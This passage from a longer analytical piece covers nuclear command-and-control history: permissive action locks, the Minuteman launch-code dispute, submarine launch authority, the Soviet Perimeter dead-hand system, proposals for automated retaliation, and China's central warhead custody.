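Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a single deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat, and make a weapon useless to a group that had seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the individual and would certainly deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. It could not fully secure a seized weapon against use, because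 a group with enough time might get around the lock. Preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

An electromechanical switch that needed a preset number would lock bombs and longer-range missiles. The switch was hard to fit to some older bombs, so these would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug instead. The plugs for these bombs and some short-range weapons would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon whose small size and likely position close to the front presented "a particularly difficult problem".

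Wiesner also sought to reassure anyone who feared that the locks would leave weapons useless in war. He explained that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American custodian at the site. If necessary, higher authorities could release it to the custodian and "thereby revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today".

This emergency path is safer than predelegation in one respect. Under predelegation the commander can act unless someone stops him, whereas a locked weapon remains unusable until higher headquarters releases the code. But headquarters has to release the code while it can still communicate, so fear of losing contact pushes it to release it early in a crisis, before anyone knows whether there will be a war. Once the custodian has the code, headquarters can't easily recover its veto. It would have to change the combinations or take back the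 weapons.

Locks reached other weapons slowly. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that some tactical nuclear weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took about two more years.

### Eight zeros

Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force kept in silos in the United States, first became operational during the Cuban missile crisis. According to a summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still waiting ten months later for a feasibility report before deciding whether to lock them. The missiles' underground launch centres eventually had a coded panel, which McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, believed kept the crews from launching without authority.

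Blair, the former launch officer, later told McNamara that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had quietly set the locks to eight zeros. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." Everyone in the launch crews knew about the zeros, Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, and their checklist required them to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in another digit. He wrote that SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock getting in the way of an authorized one.

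When the story spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with extracts from the technical manuals. In the version effective from June 1973, the dials on the panel were to be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a different number first. In the version of March 1978, the dials had a new resting position, and the checklist had a step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which described a modification intended to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability"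 by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it with the launch order instead.

This is strong evidence that before 1977 a crew did not need a code from outside to enable its missiles. The SAC history matters most because SAC had the least reason to embarrass itself, and because the history supports this conclusion whatever digits were on the dials. The evidence is weaker because the quotations come from Blair, who was a party to the dispute.

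Whether eight zeros were "the code" is harder to settle. The manual also describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the Air Force could have meant that the zeros were only the dials' resting position and the equipment supplied the real code. The denial would then be technically accurate, but the crew could still have enabled the missiles without help.

Blair's account of SAC's motive is less well supported. According to the National Park Service, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, so he could testify to what crews did in those years but not to a decision SAC made in the 1960s. None of the documents he quoted in 2015 shows that SAC chose zeros to get around McNamara.

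Even without the code, a lone officer could not launch missiles, because two officers in a launch centre had to act together and the system normally required a second crew elsewhere to join them. But the Air Force had no physical obstacle to stop several officers who agreed to launch, or attackers who captured the launch centres and could make the equipment work.

SAC fixed this as a result of trying to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty anyway. Allowing naps weakened the two-person rule, and SAC compensated by taking the code out of the launch centre.

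### Who the locks keep out

Since then, a crew in a silo launch centre has needed a code from a command post. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, explains that the Pentagon war room and its alternates, such as Strategic Command's headquarters, hold all the codes that go into a launch order. The President carries a different code, which only identifies him to the war room. If the codes in the order match those in the crew's safe, the crew assumes that the President sent it.

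The locks therefore let the command posts stop the crews from launching, but they don't let the President physically stop the command posts from ordering a launch. By Blair's account, the rollback of about 1993 left the codes in military hands, so it did not change this. Officers at a command post are subject to two-person rules, supervision and the law, but they don't need a code from the President to send a valid-looking order.

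### Submarines that cannot phone home

A missile submarine survives by hiding. It can receive orders, but transmitting may reveal its position. If it needed a code from shore to fire, an enemy might disable its missiles by destroying the headquarters that would send the code. For this reason, American missile submarines had no locks requiring such a code during the Cold War. Their crews needed a valid order to fire lawfully, and several officers had to cooperate, but everything physically needed for a launch was on board.

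The United States changed this in about 1997. A launch now requires a key from a safe on board, and nobody on board knows the combination, which arrives as part of the launch order. This gave the command posts the same veto over the submarines that they already had over the silos. Blair writes that crews would also surface to confirm a launch order if it arrived when nobody had raised the alert level beforehand. Surfacing would give up some of their concealment, so it makes sense only if the order comes without warning in what otherwise looks like peacetime.

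British missile submarines still have no lock that depends on a code from shore. On taking office, each Prime Minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, with instructions in case contact is lost. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Each letter stays in a safe inside another safe, and officials destroy it unopened after the Prime Minister leaves office.

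Before opening the letter, the captain must rule out a radio failure and establish that an attack has destroyed the British government's ability to give orders. The exact tests are secret, but they reportedly include listening for naval headquarters and for ordinary broadcasts such as BBC Radio 4. Several independent signs are better evidence than one, but each is only an absence of signals, so the captain might not know who had attacked or whether the war had ended.

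A letter that tells the captain to retaliate or to hold back gives him less discretion than Eisenhower's instructions gave his commanders. The Prime Minister has already chosen the response, and the captain judges only whether the conditions for reading the letter exist. If the letter leaves the decision to him, it is predelegation. In either case, the Prime Minister wrote the letter without knowing the circumstances in which it would be read, and can change the instruction only if the submarine can still receive messages and the crew believes them.

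Officers on board authenticate an order together, the captain gives permission to fire, and the weapon engineering officer pulls the trigger. Any of them might refuse, although another officer might then take his place. The sealed letter does not physically prevent a launch, so a captain whose key officers agreed with him could fire without opening it. The Royal Navy relies on training, selection and discipline to prevent this. China, which long kept its warheads in central storage, faces a similar choice with its own missile submarines.

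### The submarine B-59

The best-known refusal at sea occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but the crew apparently never received the explanation. They had been out of contact, the air was hot and foul, and the batteries were running down. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo along with its ordinary ones.

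According to Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might already have started and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was also aboard. Orlov recalled that Savitsky calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

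Orlov described a consultation, without a formal vote or a count of two against one. Popular versions turn it into a vote in which all three had to agree and Arkhipov alone said no. Other officers from the flotilla doubted that Savitsky had ever given the order. In Arkhipov's 1997 account, the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired past the conning tower. The captain could have taken this for an attack, dived and fought back.

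It is also unclear whose consent the rules required. By most accounts a captain could use the nuclear torpedo only on a special order from Moscow, but some officers remembered a spoken briefing before departure that suggested captains had more freedom if the Americans damaged their submarines. If the strict version is right, the rules required Moscow's approval, though the crew may have been physically able to fire without it. Arkhipov is usually considered important because his presence on B-59 meant that three people had to agree, while on other boats the agreement of the captain and the political officer was enough. He was aboard as a brigade staff officer, not as a member of the regular crew. Even if he had no formal veto, he held the same rank as Savitsky and was senior to him in the brigade, so he was well placed to argue with him.

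If Orlov was right, an objection on board worked when Moscow was out of reach. But Moscow knew the most useful fact, that the explosions were signals, and the submarine's crew did not. An objecting officer relies on the same instruments as the captain, is under the same strain, and can stop only his own vessel. If the captains of four submarines all want to fire, and each has an objector who fails to stop a wrongful launch one time in twenty, the chance that at least one submarine fires is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, assuming the failures are independent.

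One surviving submarine may be enough to deter an attack by threatening retaliation, but a code held only at the centre could fail for every submarine at once. An on-board veto is therefore a poor substitute for a central one in preventing a first shot, though it is a better one once the centre no longer exists. American submarines now need both the crew's cooperation and a code from shore to launch. Blair thinks the submarines could outlast the network that sends their orders by weeks or months. If the codes were lost with the network, the crews could not launch.

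## Perimeter, the Soviet dead-hand system

The Soviet Union also feared that its missiles might survive an attack that left nobody to order their use. Unlike American presidents, Soviet leaders would not give commanders authority in advance, so they built a dead hand, officially named Perimeter, to pass on or carry out a retaliation order after the leadership fell silent.

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff and helped to build the system. He had served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles and was on duty during the Cuban missile crisis, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). He later used computer models to show that the command network was the most vulnerable part of the nuclear forces. He and Blair, the former American launch officer, began writing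 about Perimeter in 1993.

### How it works

Yarynich described the system to the journalist Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. On his account it works in five steps:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies half dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If a link works and no further sign of attack appears for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumes that somebody who could order a counterattack is alive, and shuts down.
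4. If the links are dead, the system passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, and skips every level of command in between.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and broadcast coded launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

The command rockets were one of several backups. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post that translates Russian press reports, lists an airborne command post that could trail an 8 km antenna, aircraft that relayed orders to distant submarines, and a second type of command rocket on mobile launchers.

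Perimeter has a stricter trigger than the American instructions of 1959. At least in their unredacted text, those instructions let the Atlantic commander treat lost communications as evidence of an attack. According to Yarynich, Perimeter requires the leadership's prior consent and evidence of an explosion from instruments that do not depend on the telephone lines. A Soviet leader therefore had a full veto until he switched the system on. After that, he could stop a launch only while a link to the General Staff worked.

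Sources disagree about when the system became operational. Flight tests of the command rocket began in 1979. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, wrote that testing ended in 1982, but other accounts put the last of seven test flights in 1986. Thompson and West Hawaii Today say Perimeter entered service in 1985, and the most specific date given is January of that year. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party official who dealt with strategic weapons, remembered it being operational by the early 1980s. He may have been thinking of the rockets, which the Soviet Union could have used before the rest of the system was ready.

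### Could it fire without people?

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems, gave the strongest testimony that Perimeter could launch automatically. In December 1992 he told John Hines, who was interviewing Soviet officials for a Pentagon study, that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. He said light, radioactivity and air pressure would set off the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake might also set them off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that the Russians would activate it only in a crisis.

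Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed such a trigger. The director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's recommendation, and it "was never realized". If Surikov was right, Korobushin had described the design as working after advising Akhromeev to reject it.

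The resulting study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), includes both conversations as summaries written from notes, which Hines and colleagues rank below taped transcripts. Korobushin was interviewed for about an hour in Kataev's office, and Kataev took part, although the interviewers generally tried to question people away from their colleagues so that they would not influence one another.

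Other witnesses also disagree about how automatic the system was. Kataev said that officials had to activate it by hand in a crisis, after which sensors would trigger it. In Rijmenants (2010), a blogger's summary of Kataev's interview, the dead hand is one of two ways to launch the command rockets. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the Chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and decided it was too dangerous. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book about the system, said the same in an interview that Daily Kos (2009) published. He said three or four duty officers in a buried concrete globe outside Moscow had to decide whether to launch.

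Surikov, Danilevich, Yarynich and Hoffman agree that somebody proposed full automation and that senior officers refused it. Hoffman may have relied partly on Yarynich, but Surikov and Danilevich spoke to Hines separately. The finished system therefore probably had a human crew. The story that it was fully automatic could have started with officials who had seen the automatic design and described it as the finished system.

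The word "automatic" may have caused some of the confusion, because a Soviet missile could launch without its own crew. *Strategic Command and Control*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the Russian General Staff can fire land-based missiles directly from its command centres, bypassing the officers at the launch sites. Timoshenko likewise described the missiles responding automatically to the command rockets. Perimeter could thus remove any chance for missile crews to refuse and still leave the decision to the officers in the bunker. Korobushin went further, saying that the command rockets would also launch automatically, triggered by the sensors.

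The details are less certain than the general outline. The sequence of checks, including the wait of 15 minutes to an hour, comes from Yarynich's conversations with Thompson. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats Thompson's passage without citing another witness. Thompson found two other Russians who confirmed that the system existed, but he does not attribute the sequence to them. Hoffman listed three conditions and did not mention a wait. Some Russian commentators doubt that the builders ever added the sensors. Without them, the bunker crew would have had to determine for themselves whether a nuclear attack had taken place.

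Blair's view also changed. He presented the system as automated when he made it public in October 1993, and later called it semi-automatic. In his 1993 account, sensors would alert a bunker south of Moscow after the Kremlin had sent a coded instruction. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

### The American rockets

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order. The Emergency Rocket Communications System carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, on Blue Scout rockets from 1963 and on Minuteman II missiles from 1968 to 1991. It let the President, or whoever lawfully held his authority, send an order after other communications had failed. But a person had to give that order, and the crews who received it still had to act on it.

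Thompson notes that the United States also had sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world, but it never connected them to the rockets because it feared accidents. It relied instead on the general in Strategic Air Command's airborne command post, which flew continuously from 1961 to 1990.

Both countries therefore planned to leave the decision to a few people who would be hard for an enemy to kill. The American general was senior, held his authority in advance, and could try to reach other survivors by radio. The duty officers in the Soviet bunker might be junior, but they would receive authority only once their links to the General Staff had failed.

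### Does a dead hand calm a crisis?

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the main purpose of Perimeter was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who believed he would lose the power to retaliate if he waited might have launched on a false alarm. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because nothing would happen if the warning was wrong and somebody would still retaliate if it was right. Yarynich also pointed out that an explosion on one's own territory is much easier to confirm than a distant launch.

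This argument answers a real weakness of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. It works best for a leader who mainly wants to be sure of some retaliation, and less well for one who wants to save his missiles, because those he holds back may be destroyed in their silos. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that by the time Perimeter operates, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

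Soviet commanders seem to have planned to launch early rather than wait out an attack. Korobushin told Hines that their main aim was to launch as soon as they detected one. A launch order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every site, and radar could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. He said this left enough time to fire even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. Surikov claimed that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and still respond. Korobushin denied that anyone on the Soviet side would have started a war. Either way, Perimeter was a backup for a force that expected to fire early, and a leader under pressure could still have chosen to do so.

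There is also little evidence that the system ever calmed anyone. Thompson writes that it served this purpose well in the hottest days of the Cold War, but he gives no example of a leader who switched it on and waited. He also says it entered service in 1985, after some of the most dangerous years had passed.

Switching Perimeter on creates its own danger, because its safeguards fail if a false reading of a nuclear explosion coincides with a loss of contact with the General Staff. Suppose, as an invented example, that in a given crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading and the links have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the two are independent, both will happen once in 100,000 crises. But an earthquake or a large industrial accident could cause both. If whatever misled the sensors also cut the links half the time, both would happen once in 2,000 crises, which is 50 times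 as often. It is therefore not enough to count the safeguards without considering whether one event could defeat them together.

A real explosion need not mean an all-out attack either. A nuclear accident near a command centre, or a single unauthorised missile launch, could trigger the sensors and cut the communication lines. The response might be grossly disproportionate, since Korobushin said the dead hand would launch everything left and the Soviet military never planned limited nuclear strikes.

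Perimeter also cannot distinguish a dead leader from one who has decided not to retaliate and then lost contact. A General Secretary might survive the first explosion, learn that it was an accident and decide to do nothing. If his last cable then failed before he could switch the system off, Perimeter would transfer the decision to the bunker as if he were dead.

### The people in the bunker

If the crew does make the final decision, its members are the last people who can prevent a launch by refusing. Thompson writes that the person on duty might be a senior minister sent there by the leadership during the crisis, or a 25-year-old officer just out of the military academy. That person would be underground and cut off, with instruments indicating that the enemy had just destroyed the country. Soldiers train to follow checklists, and most of the conditions for a launch would already be met.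 Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch but do not have to. When Thompson asked what he would do in their place, he said he did not know.

The crew would also have very little evidence. An officer who doubted the sensors could not check with Moscow, because he would have authority only if communications with Moscow had failed. Blair's launch crews could not judge the wisdom of an order either, but unlike the bunker crew, they could assume that someone with more information had given it.

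The chance that someone would stop a launch also depends on how many officers must agree to it. Thompson describes one person making the decision, whereas Hoffman describes three or four. If each officer in a crew of three independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing, and all three must agree, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one stops the launch (1 − 0.8³). If any one of them can launch alone, all three must refuse to stop it, which has a less than 1 percent chance (0.2³). In practice their choices would not be independent, since they would be watching the same instruments and each other. It is unclear from the public accounts which rule applied.

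### From secret to public threat

The Soviet military told almost nobody about Perimeter. Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet side in arms negotiations during its construction, said nobody had told him about it. George Shultz, the American Secretary of State for most of Reagan's presidency, had never heard of it. Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system.

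Secrecy weakens deterrence, as with American predelegation, but it does not damage the argument about restraining Soviet leaders, who knew that the system existed. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, called it bewildering that hardly anyone knew about Perimeter and warned that such a system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust. In a war, the Americans might also have attacked Soviet command centres to prevent a larger retaliation, without knowing that the attack could set off Perimeter.

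It is unclear whether Russia has kept the system running continuously. Timoshenko wrote that it went off duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of the START I arms treaty. The Russian Defense Policy blog put a question mark beside this claim, with good reason. Yesin, who led the missile forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996 and was well placed to know about any such withdrawal, said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and had been improved. The commander of the missile forces had confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. These statements don't rule out an interruption in the 1990s, and they don't establish whether the system has sensors or who makes the final decision.

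Russian politicians now invoke the system openly. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, referred to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with President Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that, in response, he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark shows that a system the Soviet Union built in secret can become a public threat, though it is not evidence about how Perimeter works. Yarynich had suggested in 2009 that publicity might let Perimeter deter future enemies.

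### Does automation make a threat more believable?

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader can make the threat more believable by reducing their own ability to back down, as a driver in a game of chicken might do by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a leader could do this by letting a computer decide, because the computer would launch even if doing so were irrational, and no person would be left who could refuse.

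Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Each asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this scenario, President Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he kept control of the decision. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed that he had given the order.

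| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person read | One version, which stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision | One version, without that statement | Both versions, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39 percent in both versions |
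| Effect on support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Effect on the perceived risk of accidental use | More than 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported defying him. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that it would, and suggest that these attitudes were already too strong to change much.

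The results for Members of Parliament are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. The politicians became less willing to defy a threat when a computer was in charge, even though they did not think the threat was more likely to be carried out. The theory predicts that people give way because they do think so. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Their experiment did not test either explanation.

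Schwartz and Horowitz's later account of the findings for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The public's answers in the first experiment support both claims. However, the politicians did not find the threats more credible, and the second public sample's willingness to defy Putin did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

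The scenario also told participants that the automated system was on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether its opponent was bluffing. The paper acknowledges that such doubt could weaken the effect. Finally, the experiment concerned a threat in support of an invasion, so it is only indirect evidence about a system like Perimeter, which exists to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

### Proposals for an American dead hand

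In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand, and a later article made the same argument. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize it, supporters of such proposals reason that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to respond before an attack destroyed the command system, and that a machine that guaranteed retaliation would make such an attack pointless.

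The objections they collect are mostly about error. Warning systems have raised false alarms before, and a machine-learning system would have almost no real data on nuclear war to train on. Its reasoning might be too opaque for anyone to check. People tend to trust computers too much, so even an officer with the power to stop a launch might not use it, and a fast system might not leave him time. Hackers might try to set off or disable the system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

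The value of a dead hand to the United States depends on what an attack is likely to destroy. American missile submarines at sea would probably survive, so the case for a dead hand is weaker than it would be for a country whose missiles all sat in known silos. But submarine crews need a code from shore, so the network that sends the order is the weak point. A dead hand could address this by sending the codes after the command posts had failed.

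That would not require a machine to make the decision. The United States could adopt the arrangement Yarynich described, in which a system detects an attack and the loss of the leadership, then gives surviving officers the authority and codes to launch. This would ensure that somebody could retaliate while leaving some people able to refuse. It would share Perimeter's other weaknesses, including the chance that officers with little information would act after an accident. It would also provide less of the coercive advantage Schwartz and Horowitz looked for, because their theory depends on an opponent believing that nobody can stop the launch.

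The United States, Britain, France and China have all made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

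## China's central custody of nuclear warheads

China's leaders also had to prepare for an attack that might destroy their missiles or kill everyone who could order a reply. As far as outsiders can tell, they did not give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. For decades they kept nearly all their warheads in storage, away from the missiles, so a missile commander acting alone would not have had one to launch. They accepted that retaliation would be slow as a result.

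According to Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, China's leaders put strict control over any alert or launch first and a command system that could survive an attack second. She describes this as putting "negative control", which prevents use without a proper order, ahead of "positive control", which ensures that a proper order leads to a launch. These correspond to the "never" and "always" sides of Feaver's dilemma.

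### Where the warheads are

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in mid-2026. The central depot is in tunnels under the Qinling mountains in Shaanxi province, and regional bases have smaller stores. The Central Military Commission, which commands all of China's armed forces, controls the stored weapons. It also directly commands the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, but commands other services through regional headquarters.

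One Rocket Force base looks after the central stockpile, and six others command the missile brigades. Each of the six has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores warheads and prepares them for transfer. Support troops probably take the warheads to the brigades by road or rail. Cunningham writes that warheads may leave the central depot only after the Commission and the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, raise the alert level.

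Central custody serves much the same purpose as a coded lock, but releasing a weapon is slower and easier to reverse. A warhead has to travel by train or lorry, and the leaders can later order it back to the depot and check that it has arrived.

China probably has coded locks as well. In the 1990s its weapons scientists asked the United States for help with them, but the United States did not help. China probably developed its own, perhaps with Russian assistance. Cunningham points out that locks should have made separate storage of the warheads unnecessary, but China continued it. She sees this as a sign of how much its leaders value control, since separate storage makes the force less likely to survive a first strike.

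Separate storage also gives the depot's staff some practical power to refuse an order, and unlike a single launch crew, they could hold back a large part of the arsenal. This is an inference from the layout. No public evidence shows that anyone in the depot has ever refused an order or expects to judge one.

### From peacetime to launch

In April 2026 the Chinese government described its procedure to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its nuclear forces normally keep a "moderate" level of alert, the Central Military Commission raises that level if another country threatens a nuclear attack, and the forces strike back if the attack comes. Kristensen and colleagues set out a more detailed sequence that other analysts have pieced together:

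1. Units keep up their day-to-day readiness.
2. Missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security.
3. The bases move to maximum readiness, along with their air defences and ground crews.
4. Designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives.
5. A preparatory order sets the timing. Mobile launchers move to their launch sites, and silo crews begin their final work.
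6. The Commission sends the formal order to launch.

The fourth stage sounds like predelegation, but the commander still needs an order from Beijing.

Under this sequence the leaders can refuse at several points, from the first proposal to move the warheads to the final proposal to fire them. The early refusals are the most secure because they do not depend on obedience in the field. Once a brigade has fitted a warhead to a missile, the leaders must rely on the brigade's discipline and on whatever lock the warhead carries. As with American codes, fear of losing contact gives the leaders a reason to release the warheads from storage early in a crisis, while the roads and railways are still open.

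### Orders carried by hand

The Rocket Force can send orders by radio, cable, optical fibre and satellite. Its automated network also lets headquarters skip levels of command and send an order straight to a launch company, and distant commanders can follow the preparations by live video and sound. If an attack destroyed a regional base, its missile units could still receive orders. But skipping levels means the officers in between cannot question an order, much as Perimeter's command rockets bypassed the missile crews.

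If every link fails, officers may deliver the orders in person as a last resort, according to a 2004 textbook for China's missile forces that Cunningham found. The same people still have to give the order, so everyone who had a veto before the communications failed keeps it. This weakens the leaders' control less than any other fallback the nuclear powers devised for severed communications.

However, this arrangement works only for a force that can wait. The officer may have to cross a country under nuclear attack, and the unit must still be there when he arrives and believe he is genuine. Above all, someone must survive long enough to give him an order. As far as outsiders know, China has no equivalent of Perimeter's bunker, so if the leadership is silent, no order will be given.

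China also has sensors that could detect a nuclear explosion on its territory. It began building the network in 1974, and Chinese military texts list seismic waves, pressure waves, radiation and electromagnetic pulses among the signs that can be used to detect an explosion. Perimeter reportedly used some of the same signs. The Chinese network reported to the regional commands and the Central Military Commission, but Cunningham's account does not connect it to launch authority.

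Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders had predelegated nuclear authority in case an attack killed them. This is only weak evidence that they had not, since American predelegation stayed largely hidden for decades. Still, secret instructions alone would not have let a Chinese commander launch a nuclear strike, because the commander would also have needed warheads.

### Why a slow reply was acceptable

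China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, so it did not need to authorize commanders to use them against a conventional attack. That authority was the part of Eisenhower's instructions that troubled him most. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a summary of Cunningham's 2025 book of the same name, China chose cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles over nuclear threats as ways to put pressure on opponents in a limited war.

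China could also wait to retaliate because some of its missiles were likely to survive an attack. Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. To deter an attack, China needs only enough surviving missiles to make attacking not worthwhile, so it does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land.

Finally, Kristensen and colleagues think that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow rising tension, perhaps including a conventional war, which would leave time to fit the warheads. This is the weakest of the three reasons because it depends on the leaders reading the crisis correctly and acting on it. They might hesitate to move warheads for fear that the enemy would think they were preparing to strike first.

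This arrangement is vulnerable to a decapitation strike. Very few people can order an alert, and if they died before giving the order, the warheads might never leave storage. The Rocket Force has reserve and rear command posts, but Cunningham writes that it staffs them only after the alert level has risen, so they would be empty during a surprise attack in peacetime. Many of the warheads would also be in a small number of places, although the central depot is deep inside a mountain.

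Conventional weapons could create the same danger. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon thinks China might consider a nuclear strike if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or command system. If so, bombing Chinese headquarters in a war over Taiwan might provoke the nuclear attack that the no-first-use pledge seems to rule out.

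### Silos and launch on warning

Since 2020 China has been building three fields of silos for solid-fuel missiles in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Silos are visible in satellite images, so they are easier to find than launchers in mountain tunnels. A missile that stays in its silo during an attack may not survive, which gives China more reason to keep a warhead on it and to launch it on warning.

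It is uncertain whether China has done this. In its 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon said China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they accept that it could have happened unseen. Even a loaded silo may hold a missile without a warhead.

The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s, and Kristensen and colleagues can reach that figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. This suggests that China has made warheads for the missiles in those silos, but it does not show where it keeps them. In the notes to the table of Chinese forces, Kristensen (2026) estimated that about 34 warheads, or one in eighteen, might have been on missiles in January 2026, and called the figure considerably uncertain. The estimate rests partly on what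 American officials have said about exercises and submarine patrols.

China could also keep the warheads close to the silos without loading them. There are underground installations at Hami, and workers were still digging tunnels at Yumen in March 2026. Kristensen and colleagues think some of these could be warhead stores. Brigade personnel probably fit the warheads at the silo fields, whereas elsewhere the work takes place at the regional base. Local storage would shorten the warheads' journey to the silos from days or hours to perhaps minutes. It would preserve the leaders' veto if the guards answered to a separate chain of command, but weaken it if they answered to the brigade commander.

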